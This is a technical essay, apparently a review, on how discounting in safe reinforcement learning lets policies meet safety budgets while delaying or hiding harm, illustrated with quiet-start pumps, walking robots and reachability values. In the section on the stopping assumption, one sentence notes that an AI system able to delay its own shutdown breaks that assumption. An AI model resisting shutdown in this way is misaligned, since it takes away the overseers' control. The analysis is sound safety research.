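*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) describes a related split in experiments with simulated walking robots, where a step costs 1 if the robot exceeds a speed limit. The budget, again 25, applies to an episode's total undiscounted cost, which the evaluation measures. The value functions, which estimate future cost during training, learn from discounted targets. The undiscounted evaluation would catch a robot that starts speeding at step 368, with a total cost of 632, but only if the episode outlasts the quiet period. A 300-step test would record no speeding from this robot, making it look safer than one that exceeds the limit on 2% of steps from the start.

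Another possible remedy is to keep the discount and tighten the budget. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) consider robots that must, with a given probability, stay within a safe set of states for a whole run. They show that a suitable limit on cumulative cost can imply this requirement, although the two are not equivalent. When γ is below 1, an exact guarantee needs a budget reduced by a factor that contains γ to the power of the run's length, because a violation at the last step is weighted by that power of γ.

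Limiting the rate of dangerous steps requires a similar reduction in the budget. Among patterns with more than 100 dangerous steps in 1,000, the one with the lowest discounted cost puts 101 dangerous steps at the very end. At γ = 0.99 that cost is 0.0076, so the budget has to fall from 10 to below 0.0076 to rule out every such pattern. A single dangerous step anywhere in the first 486 would then exceed the budget, even though the designer was willing to accept 100. The guarantee holds, but the specification now comes close to banning early danger while tolerating some late danger.

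### Six states in a line

The quiet-start policy satisfies a constraint on a discounted measure by delaying harm. When the goal is instead to minimise the discounted cost, a policy that causes harm forever can have the lowest cost even without a quiet start. Georgiev and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for planning problems, in which a system has to reach a goal state at the lowest cost. All costs are strictly positive until the system reaches the goal and stops.

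Their Proposition 3 assumes that one policy reaches the goal at a finite total cost, and that another follows a path containing a cycle, so that it returns to the same state again and again. The proposition then states that there are a cost function and a discount factor for which the policy with the lowest discounted cost has an infinite undiscounted cost. The proof compares the two. If one trip round a cycle of N steps has discounted cost c, going round for ever costs

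c + γ^N c + γ^(2N) c + … = c/(1−γ^N)

which is finite. The best route to the goal also has a finite discounted cost, and one can choose the step costs and γ so that the cycle is cheaper. The optimal policy then never arrives, and since every step costs something, its undiscounted total grows without limit. The proposition says that this happens for some costs and some discount factor, not for all of them. How worrying it is therefore depends on how ordinary those choices are.

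The paper's example has six states in a line, numbered 0 to 5. The system starts at 0, and the goal is 5. At each step it moves one place left or right, except that moving left from state 0 leaves it there. A step from state x has a cost of x + 1, so the walk to the goal has a total cost of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, after which the system stops and incurs no further cost. Staying at state 0 has a cost of 1 per step for ever, so after 16 steps its undiscounted total is higher than that of walking to the goal.

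With discounting, staying costs 1/(1−γ), and it beats the walk whenever

1/(1−γ) < 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴

Multiplying both sides by 1−γ and simplifying gives 5γ⁴ < 1 + γ + γ² + γ³. The two sides are equal at γ ≈ 0.916. Below that value, the policy with the lowest discounted cost stays at state 0 and never reaches the goal. At γ = 0.9, for example, the discounted cost is 10 for staying and 11.43 for walking.

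The choice also depends on where the system starts. At γ = 0.9, a system that starts at state 2 continues to the goal because doing so has a discounted cost of 10.65, compared with 12.9 for turning back. A system that starts at state 1 turns back and stays at state 0 forever.

Suppose the costs in this example are units of harm, and a safety specification limits discounted harm to 10 at γ = 0.9. Staying at state 0 forever meets the limit, with a discounted total of exactly 10. Walking to the goal, either immediately or after a wait of any length, exceeds it slightly. The specification therefore forbids every policy whose total undiscounted harm is finite, but allows one that causes harm forever.

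### Whether a larger discount factor helps

Raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the system go to the goal, because staying in the six-state line then has a cost of 100 and walking has a cost of 14.6. Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge the "more optimistic interpretation" that a careful choice of discount factor would prevent the danger, but they reject it. They consider discounting a heuristic as troublesome as potential functions in motion planning, which steer a robot downhill on an artificial landscape whose lowest point is the goal but can leave it stuck in a hollow along the way. One can move the discount factor as close to 1 as possible, they write, "hoping to fend off the problem of ignoring the goal".

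This reply is more an analogy than an argument, and the optimistic reading is correct for a single known problem. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves something close to it for a system that is currently violating its safety requirement but can reach a set of states from which it causes no further violations. Reaching that set takes a limited number of steps, so the discounted cost of getting there stays limited however close γ is to 1. If the system stays outside the set, violations keep recurring, and their discounted sum grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The policy with the lowest discounted cost therefore enters the set for all γ close enough to 1.

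How close γ must be to 1 depends on the problem. Suppose that replacing a faulty filter spills one unit per step for 100 steps, while leaving it in place leaks a tenth of a unit per step forever. The discounted harm is (1−γ^100)/(1−γ) for replacement and 0.1/(1−γ) for the leak. Replacement therefore does less harm only if γ^100 exceeds 0.9, which requires γ above about 0.99895. This means the effective horizon must be at least about 950 steps, even though the replacement takes only 100. Judging whether a discount factor is large enough requires knowing how much harm the repair would do and how large the leak is.

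Lengthening the line of states has the same effect. With sixteen states instead of six, under the same cost rule, the walk takes 15 steps and costs 120. At γ = 0.99 its discounted cost is 109, against 100 for staying, so the system never leaves state 0. At γ = 0.999 the system stays there once the walk takes 45 steps. The effective horizon is then 1,000 steps, much longer than the walk, but the system chooses by comparing costs. The walk costs 1,035 in total, while staying, at one unit per step for ever, has a discounted cost of 1,000. A designer who checks only that the horizon exceeds the length of the task would miss the problem.

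A larger γ is easier to defend when the task is short and certain to end. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) uses a discounted cost constraint instead of limiting the probability that anything goes wrong during a course of treatment. It justifies this by keeping the planning horizon modest and γ sufficiently close to 1, an argument it calls heuristic. In a treatment with 20 decisions and γ = 0.99, the last decision still has 83% of the first one's weight, so a policy gains little by postponing harm.

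A system with no fixed end has no such protection against the quiet start. In the line of states, a high enough γ below 1 always makes the walk worthwhile, but no γ below 1 rules out the quiet start, because the formula gives a finite T for every such γ and every budget above zero. With a permitted rate of 10%, raising γ to 0.9999 lengthens the quiet period to 23,025 steps, or about six and a half hours at one step a second, and the system may then do the maximum harm at every step for years. Georgiev and colleagues mention the alternative of optimising the average cost per step, which for this policy is C, however long it waits.

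## Bounds on the discounted probability of failure

The quiet-start policy causes damage by repeating the same harm at every step, but some failures can happen only once. Suppose waste from the pump can seep into the groundwater, where nobody can remove it, and any later seepage makes no further difference. A designer can assign a cost of 1 to the step at which the waste first reaches the groundwater and 0 to every other step. The undiscounted total of a run is then either 0 or 1, and its average over all runs is the probability of failure. The discounted sum of the same costs also lies between 0 and 1, but whether it can be treated as a probability depends on when and why the system stops running.

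### An average over run lengths

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, present SAILR, a training method in which a backup policy takes over when the learning system proposes an action that is too risky. They assume a set of unsafe states that the system can never leave, and they require

(1−γ) × (P_0 + γP_1 + γ²P_2 + …) ≥ 1 − δ

where P_h is the probability that the system stays safe from step 0 to step h, and δ is the tolerated probability of failure. The weights (1−γ)γ^h add up to 1, so the left-hand side is a weighted average, over all run lengths, of the probability of having stayed safe. The shortest run has the largest weight. At γ = 0.99, runs that end before step 69 have half the total.

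Subtracting both sides from 1 gives the same condition in terms of failure. Let F_h = 1 − P_h be the probability that the system has failed by step h. Then

(1−γ) × (F_0 + γF_1 + γ²F_2 + …) ≤ δ

A failure at step t counts in F_t and in every later term. The weights of those terms sum to (1−γ)(γ^t + γ^(t+1) + …) = γ^t. The left-hand side is therefore the sum over t of γ^t times the probability of first failing at step t. This is the expected discounted cost when the first failure costs 1, so the constraint is a discounted cost bound with budget δ.

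Wagener and colleagues split the unsafe set into an entry state with a cost of 1 and a final state with no cost, so that the cost occurs only once. They count a run of length h as steps 0 to h−1 in the main text, but as steps 0 to h in the proof, as above. Stopping at h−1 multiplies the discounted sum by one more factor of γ, which lowers it by 1% at γ = 0.99.

### If the system really stops

The discounted sum is the probability that the system fails before it stops, if after each step it stops for good with probability 1−γ, whatever it has done so far. Such a system reaches step t with probability γ^t. To first fail at step t, it has to reach that step and its policy has to lead to a first failure there. Since the stopping is independent of everything else, the two probabilities multiply. Adding the products over all steps gives the discounted sum.

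With δ = 5%, a compliant system of this kind has at most a 5% chance of failing before it stops. At γ = 0.99, it runs for an average of 100 steps, which is the effective horizon. A policy that would certainly fail at step 299 is fairly safe, because only 4.95% of runs last that long.

The same reasoning explains discounted rewards. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) writes the value of a state as (1−γ)r + γ(r + V), where r is the current reward and V is the value of the next state. The system gets r, and then the run ends with probability 1−γ or continues with probability γ. But the discount factor is there to make the algorithm converge, so its value is not evidence of how often a machine stops.

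*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* defines its constraint using a random stopping step, which is drawn independently of the system's behaviour and equals t with probability (1−γ)γ^t. It also defines a survival process that always continues after a step without a violation and may end after a step with one. The constraint requires this process to last through the stopping step with at least a chosen probability ρ. If any violation ends the process at once, this is SAILR's constraint with ρ = 1−δ. The experiments use a softer rule, in which the chance of continuing falls exponentially with the size of the violation. In the walking experiments, the process has about an 82% chance of continuing after a violation of size 1. The current reward and the weight of all later rewards shrink by the same factor, so a violation shortens the horizon over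 which the system can collect reward.

In those experiments, simulated humanoids with up to 90 muscles learned to walk within limits on speed, joint torque and force against the ground. On the 90-muscle model, the method's best gait matched human movement for 62.9% of the gait cycle, compared with 64.6% for a specialised method, and it appeared after 21 million training steps instead of 90 million. A walker that exceeds one of these limits has a worse gait, which it can correct at the next step, so an average that favours early steps does little harm. In the version the researchers used, the simulation continues after the survival process has ended, and only the reward stops counting.

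For irreversible failures, the paper acknowledges that its constraint is a weaker guarantee than pointwise safety, which would require a high probability of survival at every step. The constraint applies to survival averaged over a random horizon "rather than hard pointwise safety". The paper proves that pointwise safety implies a bound on the average, but not the converse. The counterexample is a system that is certain to survive until step m and certain to fail there. It scores 1 − γ^m, which is 95.05% for m = 299 and approaches 100% as m grows. Where a designer needs certified exclusion of unsafe actions, the paper recommends adding or substituting other methods, such as shielding, which blocks those actions as the system runs.

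### If the system keeps running

Now suppose that the pump does not stop. With δ = 5% and γ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to contaminate the groundwater at step 299 still complies with the bound. As with the delayed burst of the tank, discounting reduces the probability of failure from 1 to 0.99^299 ≈ 4.95%, which is below δ.

A policy can also comply without delaying anything. Let the pump have the same small chance q of contaminating the groundwater at every step, and let x be its discounted probability of failure. At each step it either fails or moves on to the next step in the same position as before, so x = q + γ(1−q)x, which gives

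x = q / (1 − γ(1−q))

Setting x to 5% gives q ≈ 0.0526%, or about 1 in 1,900. At one step a minute, a pump with this risk contaminates the groundwater after about 32 hours on average. The table shows the probability that each policy has failed after a given number of steps.

| Steps run | Certain failure at step 299 | Constant chance of 0.0526% per step | Highest for any compliant policy |
|---|---|---|---|
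| 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 0% | 5.1% | 13.5% |
| 300 | 100% | 14.6% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 40.9% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |

The last column follows from the weights. A failure within the first N steps has a weight of at least γ^(N−1), so its probability can be at most δ/γ^(N−1). From 300 steps on, this bound exceeds 1, so the constraint no longer limits that probability.

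The constant-risk policy has no quiet period or change of behaviour that an inspector could detect. It requires no clock or memory, and it can arise from ordinary wear or carelessness, without an optimiser exploiting the discount. It is also harder to catch by testing, since a 300-step test always exposes the delayed failure but exposes the constant risk in only about 15% of cases. Recalculating the discounted probability later does not help, because the result is still 5% at any step where the pump has not yet failed.

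SAILR's rule for interventions can let such a policy through. The backup policy takes over if taking a proposed action and then following the backup would raise the discounted probability of failure by more than a threshold η, compared with following the backup immediately. Suppose that the backup is perfectly safe and η is 0.05%. The rule then never blocks an action that has a 0.05% chance of causing failure at the next step. Wagener and colleagues prove that, with exact estimates, a policy under this rule has a discounted probability of failure at most η/(1−γ) above the backup's, which is 5% when γ = 0.99. A policy that takes the risky action at every step stays within that limit, at 4.7%, but has a 39% chance of failing within 1,000 steps. With η = 0, the rule would block the action. In the researchers' experiments with two simulated robots, SAILR had far fewer unsafe training runs than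 standard methods, as measured by an undiscounted count.

SAILR also assumes that reward is zero after a failure, which gives an optimiser an incentive to avoid failing. The incentive is weaker for later failures, because at γ = 0.99 the rewards from step 299 onwards make up only 5% of the discounted total. If running the pump harder brings 6% more reward at every step until it contaminates the groundwater at step 299, the optimiser will choose this over running it safely forever.

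### Leaving the discount out

Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, discount rewards but hold that a probability of failure used to ensure safety "cannot be discounted". They do not argue the point at length, but one of their examples supports it. A system starts next to a failure state, with one middle position between the start and the goal. It loses 1 unit of reward per move, at a discount factor of 0.95, so it does best by ending the run quickly, which means heading for the failure state. Each move from the start goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and otherwise in the opposite direction. From the middle position, the system reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and returns to the start with probability 0.7.

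Heading for the failure state leads to failure with probability 0.7/(1 − 0.7 × 0.3), or 88.6%, which exceeds the example's limit of 85%. If the failure were also discounted by 0.95 per step, the result would be 0.665/(1 − 0.9025 × 0.21), or 82.1%, which is within the limit, and the optimiser would choose to head for the failure state. The discount can therefore do harm even in a short task, since the average run under this policy lasts fewer than two moves and the effective horizon is 20. However, the discount would change whether the policy meets the limit only for limits between 82.1% and 88.6%, and Lee and colleagues picked 85% to demonstrate a different problem, in which a simple learning method keeps switching between two policies.

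Without a discount, the designer must choose how long the guarantee lasts. A joint chance constraint limits the probability of any failure during a fixed run of N steps. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) notes that one can rewrite the usual form of this problem as a constrained MDP with extra information in the state, and solve it by dynamic programming.

 

Tolerating some failures can also let a policy lower its expected cost by failing. In an example from *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, one action costs nothing and is certain to be unsafe, while the other costs 1 and is safe half the time. Minimising expected cost therefore means choosing the first action as often as the constraint allows. The paper proposes counting costs only over safe runs, which removes the saving.

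In an endless run, any constant risk per step, however small, leads to eventual failure with probability 1, so an undiscounted limit rules it out. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) discounts the operating cost but applies its safety requirement to the entire path. It describes computing a policy for such problems without conservative approximations as an open challenge. The traditional approximation for a run of N steps divides the permitted probability of failure among the steps. With equal shares, 5% over 1,000 steps becomes 0.005% per step, and the share approaches zero as N grows.

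A designer who keeps the discount can limit the error by making the effective horizon much longer than the run. Mestres and colleagues show that, for a run that ends at step T, the probability of failure exceeds the permitted probability δ by an amount at most of order δT(1−γ). For T = 100, γ = 0.999 and δ = 5%, their correction factor guarantees a probability of failure of at most 5.3%. For T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the same formula gives a figure far above 100%, so it provides no useful bound.

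The discounted probability of an event never exceeds the true probability, because later occurrences count for less. This makes it a conservative estimate when the event is desirable. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts the probability that a system reaches a base set of states without a violation on the way, so a system that scores 95% arrives safely at least 95% of the time. When the event is a failure, the same underestimate makes the system look safer than it is.

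### When the stopping assumption holds

The stopping interpretation is valid only if the system has a real chance of being shut down or replaced, equal to 1 − γ at each step. Suppose operators replace the pump at random, once every ten years on average, and a step takes a minute. The chance of replacement is then about 1.9 × 10^−7 per step, while γ = 0.99 implies 1%. The pump with a constant risk of 0.0526% per step contaminates the groundwater before it is replaced in 99.96% of cases. Setting γ to 1 − 1.9 × 10^−7 makes the 5% figure correct, but lowers the permitted risk to about 1 in 100 million per step.

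The chance of stopping also has to be the same at every step. If every pump runs for exactly 100 steps, the average life is the one γ = 0.99 implies, but a compliant policy can fail in 13.5% of runs by putting all the risk in the last step. An undiscounted limit over 100 steps is better for a system with a fixed service life.

Independence from the policy is harder to ensure. If operators replace pumps that they see spill, a pump that spills nothing for 299 steps stays in service until the step at which it fails. An AI system that can delay its own shutdown violates the assumption more directly. A lottery that removes machines from service regardless of their record would satisfy the assumption.

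Even then, the 5% applies to one run, and the groundwater stays contaminated when a pump is replaced. If an identical pump replaces each one that stops, and each has a 5% chance of contaminating the groundwater, the chance that at least one does so is 40% after ten pumps and over 99% after a hundred.

Harm can also occur after the system has stopped. If the pump fills the storage tank at step 0 and an operator shuts the pump down at step 200, the tank still bursts at step 459. Under the stopping interpretation, the burst counts only in runs where the pump is still running at step 459, but the tank bursts in every run unless someone empties it.

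## Discounted safety values in reachability-based learning

Summed costs and failure probabilities measure how much harm to expect. Reachability analysis, a method from control theory, asks whether a system that starts in a given state will ever enter an unsafe one. An engineer gives each state x a safety margin l(x), which is positive if the state is unsafe and zero or negative if it is safe. Under a fixed policy, the safety value V of a state is the worst margin that the system will have from then on:

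V(x_0) = the largest of l(x_0), l(x_1), l(x_2), …

The state is safe if V is zero or less, and the further V lies below zero, the larger the safety margin.

For the river beside the pump, the margin is the concentration of waste minus the legal limit. A policy that keeps the river 1 unit below the limit forever has a value of −1. If the storage tank bursts and raises the concentration to 1 unit above the limit, the value is 1, whether the burst comes in ten minutes or in ten years. A second burst of the same size does not change the value, which is the largest margin ever reached. This measure has no budget and no horizon, so delaying the harm does not improve a policy's value.

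### Why learning needs a discount

The safety value satisfies the equation V(x) = max{l(x), V(next x)}, since the worst margin occurs either now or later. Engineers traditionally solve this equation on a grid of states, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Reinforcement learning avoids the grid by starting from a guess and correcting that guess by repeatedly applying the equation to observed states.

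However, the equation has many wrong solutions. If every margin lies between −1 and 1, then V = 5 everywhere satisfies it, because the larger of l(x) and 5 is always 5. A learner whose first guess is too high therefore never corrects it. In *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018), Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues showed the problem with a simulated object that had to keep its position and speed within set ranges. When they started from a guess of zero for every state, the undiscounted calculation failed to converge. From the same guess, their discounted version came within 0.0003 of the answer it reached from the standard starting point.

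The best-known discounted version comes from Fisac and colleagues, who proposed it in 2019. As Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, write it, the discounted safety Bellman equation is

V(x) = (1−γ) l(x) + γ max{l(x), V(next x)}

If two guesses differ by at most e, applying this equation once leaves them at most γe apart. This makes the operation a contraction, so the equation has exactly one solution, and applying it repeatedly converges to that solution from any starting guess. In the river example, at a state with margin −1 and γ = 0.99, the wrong guess of 5 becomes −0.01 + 4.95 = 4.94 after one application and keeps falling.

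### A violation 69 steps away

The discount can change the sign of the value, and the sign is what tells safe states from unsafe ones. Suppose the margin is −m until step T, when a lasting violation of size v begins. From step T on, the present margin and the worst future margin are both v, so V = v. One step earlier, V = −(1−γ)m + γv. Working back to the start gives

V = γ^T v − (1−γ^T) m

The true value is v for every T. The discounted value is positive only while γ^T exceeds m/(m+v). If m = v, γ^T must exceed one half, so at γ = 0.99 a state looks safe when the violation is 69 or more steps away. At one step per minute, the discounted value gives little more than an hour's warning. The result is the same if the violation lasts a single step.

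In general, the equation labels the state safe when T is at least ln(1+v/m)/ln(1/γ). The table gives this delay in whole steps.

| Size of violation compared with earlier margin | Delay at γ = 0.99 | Delay at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 10 | 96 |
| Equal | 69 | 693 |
| 10 times | 239 | 2,397 |
| 100 times | 460 | 4,613 |

The error is worse when the river is cleaner before the burst. If the concentration is 10 units below the limit and then rises to 1 unit above it, the equation misses the burst even when it is only 10 steps away.

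Chen and colleagues also mention that γ can be read as the probability that the run continues after each step. The worst margin is then v with probability γ^T and −m otherwise, and V is its expected value.

When calculated exactly, the discounted value never exceeds the true one, so its only errors are labeling unsafe states safe. These errors matter most when the harm is already unavoidable. A controller that blocks every action leading to a state with a positive value would let the system fill the tank if the burst were at least 69 steps away. It would first detect the danger 68 steps before the burst, when no action could prevent it.

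*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) still builds on the 2019 equation, adding a second value function for the task. The safety value caps the task value, so the policy cannot make up for danger by collecting more reward. The paper proves that the learned policy remains in its safe set, and it reports almost no violations in simulated control tasks with adversarial disturbances. However, it identifies that set from the sign of the discounted value only in the limit as γ approaches 1. With γ fixed at 0.99, a set identified this way could include the state in which the tank has just been filled.

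### Looking further ahead in each update

Chen and colleagues keep the same definition of safety but change how a learner estimates the value. The 2019 equation uses a one-step lookahead. Their method, λ-Reachability, draws a random number of steps n, with mean 1/(1−λ), and takes the worst margin observed over those steps. With probability δ^n, it also uses the current estimate for the final state.

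The two parameters serve separate purposes. Chen and colleagues prove that the update is a contraction whenever δ is below 1, and that its solution approaches the true safety value as λ approaches 1. The 2019 equation uses γ for both purposes, so γ must be below 1 for stability and close to 1 for accuracy. With λ = δ = 0.99, their main setting, one round of exact updates cuts the largest possible error by about half, while the 2019 equation at γ = 0.99 cuts it by 1%. With λ = 0, the average target equals that of the 2019 equation with γ = δ.

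The sign can still be wrong at any λ below 1. In the river example with m = v = 1, solving their equation at λ = δ = 0.99 with no limit on the look-ahead gives

V = 2 × 0.99^T × (1 + 0.01T) − 1

This value stays positive up to T = 166, so the method detects a burst more than twice as far ahead as the 2019 equation does, but misses one 167 steps away. Raising λ to 0.999 while keeping δ fixed extends the detection range to about 800 steps.

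The experiments used a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. For each task, the researchers first trained a policy, then learned its safety value in simulation. They disturbed the robot with pushes or thrown balls and measured how early the value turned positive, as a fraction of the longest possible warning time. They also counted how often the value incorrectly indicated that a state was safe before a violation. The baseline was the 2019 equation, with γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99 during training.

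| Test | Share of possible warning, λ = 0.99 | Share of possible warning, 2019 equation | Dangerous states labelled safe, λ = 0.99 | Dangerous states labelled safe, 2019 equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 99.98% | 22.05% | 0.21% | 49.31% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 97.92% | 21.94% | 6.49% | 59.68% |
| Simulation, obstacles | 99.40% | 22.61% | 6.12% | 60.47% |
| Real robot, flat ground | 80.91% | 62.07% | 20.31% | 45.21% |
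| Real robot, obstacles | 73.59% | 13.52% | 30.54% | 72.20% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the baseline's poor results to slow learning, because each one-step update passes information about a violation back by only one step. Their other tests support this explanation. Limiting the look-ahead to 50 steps instead of 200 made little difference, which suggests that most falls and collisions came soon after the disturbance. The experiments therefore provide much more evidence about how fast the two methods learn than about harm hundreds of steps away. In their labels, the researchers also assumed that a robot that was safe at the end of a finite episode would stay safe forever.

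A longer look-ahead did not always give more warning. In tests of the real robot on flat ground, λ = 0.5, which looks two steps ahead on average, gave 84.26% of the possible warning, slightly more than λ = 0.99. The researchers suggest that noisy sensor readings made long predictions less reliable. They recommend matching the average look-ahead to the usual time to failure, so a designer again needs to know roughly when harm will occur.

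### Keeping the sign

In 2018, Akametalu and colleagues considered and rejected discounting each margin separately and taking the largest result. This method protects the sign, because multiplying by γ^t never turns a positive number negative, but it makes a safe state's distant future look more dangerous than its present even when nothing changes. For example, if the river stays 1 unit below the limit, the discounted margins are −1, −0.99, −0.98 and so on, rising towards zero.

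They shifted the margins instead. With signs reversed to match the convention here, and with L as the largest size that a margin can have, their value is

V = −L + the largest of γ^t (l(x_t) + L)

A river that stays 1 unit below the limit now keeps its value of −1, but the shift brings back the sign error. With L = m = v = 1, a burst at step T gives a value of 2γ^T − 1, as in the 2019 equation, so the state again looks safe when the burst is 69 or more steps away.

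Akametalu and colleagues acknowledge that no single level of this value separates safe states from unsafe ones. A positive value proves that a state is unsafe, but unsafe states can also have negative values. To prove that a state is safe, they need an upper limit τ on how long the system can take to reach its worst margin. The state is then safe if its value is below −L(1−γ^τ). At γ = 0.99 and L = 1, this threshold is −0.10 for τ = 10 and −0.95 for τ = 300. With the second threshold, the test would not certify a river that stays 0.9 units below the limit forever.

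In their experiments, the two thresholds bounded the true safe set from inside and outside, and a lower discount rate brought them closer together. Because a contraction converges from any starting guess, they could also solve the problem on a coarse grid first and use the solution as the starting guess on a finer one. This reduced the computing time from 1.11 to 0.24 seconds on the finest grid for the moving object, but only from 352 to 351 seconds in a pursuit game with three state variables.

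El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, return to the plain discounted margin, in a form that Choi and colleagues had introduced earlier. For a system that moves in steps, and with positive margins again meaning danger, the equation is

V(x) = max{l(x), γ V(next x)}

The paper proves that the sign of the value shows whether the system can reach the target set, which in a safety problem is the set of unsafe states. It also proves that the update is a contraction with a unique solution, which matches the solution of the continuous-time equations from control theory. In numerical experiments, the boundary between states that can reach the target set and states that cannot lined up with the boundary from standard methods.

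The table compares the three equations in the river example, with m = v = 1 and every parameter set to 0.99. The true value is −1 in the last row and 1 in all the others.

| Steps until the burst | 2019 equation | λ-Reachability | Plain discounted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 69 | −0.0003 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 167 | −0.63 | −0.003 | 0.19 |
| 300 | −0.90 | −0.61 | 0.05 |
| 688 | −0.998 | −0.98 | 0.00099 |
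| No burst | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The values in the last column never have the wrong sign, but they no longer show how much margin a safe state has. Over an endless run, every state from which no violation follows has a value of exactly 0, whether the river is 1 unit below the limit or 10, so the test for danger must be strictly "greater than zero". Akametalu and colleagues had a good reason for the shift, because it preserves the margin of safe states, although it can make the sign wrong. For a yes-or-no safety check, the sign matters more, as long as the computation can distinguish 0.00099 from 0.

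### Discounting a safe arrival

Discounting a good outcome instead of a bad one keeps the error on the cautious side. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* does this with a safe-arrival score for how soon a backup policy safely reaches the base set, a small region that a simple controller provably never leaves. In a system without randomness, the score is β^N if the policy arrives safely after N steps, where β is the discount factor, and 0 if it fails or never arrives.

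The safety guarantee does not depend on this score. At each step, a separate layer predicts what would happen if the backup policy took over, then replaces the proposed action with the nearest one that still allows a safe return to the base set. A badly trained backup policy would shrink the region in which the system may operate, but the guarantee would still hold within that region. The guarantee assumes a known model of the system's motion and a starting state inside the region.

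In experiments on a simulated quadrotor's looping flight, the learned backup policy could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for a hand-designed one. All 10,000 test episodes were safe with the protective layer in place, but none were when the researchers removed it after training. Adding the layer only after training restored full safety but made the quadrotor follow its path 41% to 45% less accurately.

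Discounted arrival can greatly underestimate the probability of success on long tasks. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, study systems that must, with at least a chosen probability, reach a goal without entering an unsafe state. They prove that their discounted value is a lower bound on the probability of success. At γ = 0.99, however, the bound is only 4.9% for a system that is certain to succeed after 300 steps, so the system would fail a 95% requirement checked against the bound.

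Pan and colleagues say that tuning γ alone cannot remove the effect. For a task of known length, a γ close enough to 1 makes the loss small, but at any fixed γ, a longer task makes it large again. They correct for this by dividing the value by the average of γ^T over successful runs, where T is the arrival time. The result approximates the true probability of success, but the lower-bound proof applies only to the original value.

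### Zero budgets and numerical tolerance

For summed costs, a budget of exactly zero rules out every kind of harm, including the tank's delayed burst. For any γ, the expected discounted sum is zero only if the probability of harm is zero at every step, so the quiet start and the constant small risk also violate the bound.

A zero budget works only for harm that the system can avoid entirely. The pump cannot avoid spilling something once its filter clogs, so the designer has to allow a positive budget for ordinary spills. A separate budget of zero may be reasonable for groundwater contamination.

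A verifier's numerical tolerance again acts as a small budget. With a tolerance of 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the verifier does not detect a single unit of harm 688 steps away, the same delay at which the plain discounted margin falls below 0.001. It also does not detect a continuous harm of one unit per step that starts at step 1,146. Double-precision arithmetic rounds 0.99^t to zero after about 74,000 steps, which is less than a day at one step per second.

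In practice the error is often far larger than 0.001. Akametalu and colleagues stopped their calculations when two successive rounds differed by less than 0.001. At γ = 0.99, the standard contraction bound, which they also give, guarantees only that the answer is within 0.1 of the true solution. An error of that size can hide a unit violation 230 steps away. Learned values are even less accurate. On flat ground in simulation, the value Chen and colleagues learned with λ = 0.99 had a mean squared error of 0.09, or a typical error of 0.3. If a sign-preserving value had errors of that size, a unit violation 120 steps away would be hard to distinguish from no violation.

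For a finite model, a designer can avoid the tolerance by leaving out the discounted sum. A computer can list every state that the policy reaches with positive probability and check whether any action the policy takes there has a positive cost. The search does not depend on γ, and it ends once it finds no new states.

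## Limits on long-run average cost

A budget of zero cannot cover the pump's ordinary spills, and over an endless run their undiscounted total exceeds any fixed budget. One proposed repair is to limit the harm per step instead of the total. The average cost of a policy is the limit, as N grows, of

E[c_0 + c_1 + … + c_(N−1)] / N

and the specification requires this average to be at most a rate l.

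### Why waiting no longer helps

The pump that flushes its filter at every clog spills half a unit about once in 51 steps. Its average cost is 0.0098 per step, so it meets a limit of l = 0.01. The pump that stops flushing at step 769 meets the discounted bound, but its long-run average cost is 1, a hundred times the limit. A quiet-start policy that waits T steps and then does harm C per step has done C(N − T) harm in total after N steps. Its average harm per step is C(1 − T/N), which approaches C as N grows, however long the policy waits. A verifier has to calculate the long-run average from a model, because a test that stops before step T measures an average of zero.

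In *ACPO*, Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024) argue for average costs in reinforcement learning. They claim in the introduction, without a proof or an example, that discounted costs lead an optimiser to policies that are "short-term safe but not long-term". The quiet-start policy shows that a discounted bound permits such policies, but an optimiser gains from them only if the reward comes well before the harm, as with the storage tank, or if the reward has a larger discount factor than the harm.

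### How ACPO works

Average-Constrained Policy Optimization (ACPO) adapts Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a method for discounted costs that improves a policy in small steps. Before each step, CPO predicts the new policy's reward and cost from data gathered under the old one, and a formula bounds the prediction error. Setting γ = 1 in CPO does not produce a method for averages, because the formula contains the factor γ/(1−γ). This factor is 99 at γ = 0.99 and 999 at γ = 0.999, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the bound becomes too loose to be useful.

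Agnihotri and colleagues derive a bound that depends on how quickly the influence of the system's starting state fades. The bound includes the factor 1/√(1−λ), where λ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities. This factor is close to 1 when the influence fades within a few steps, but 100 when λ = 0.9999. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the influence fades slowly, which is also when harm may take longest to appear.

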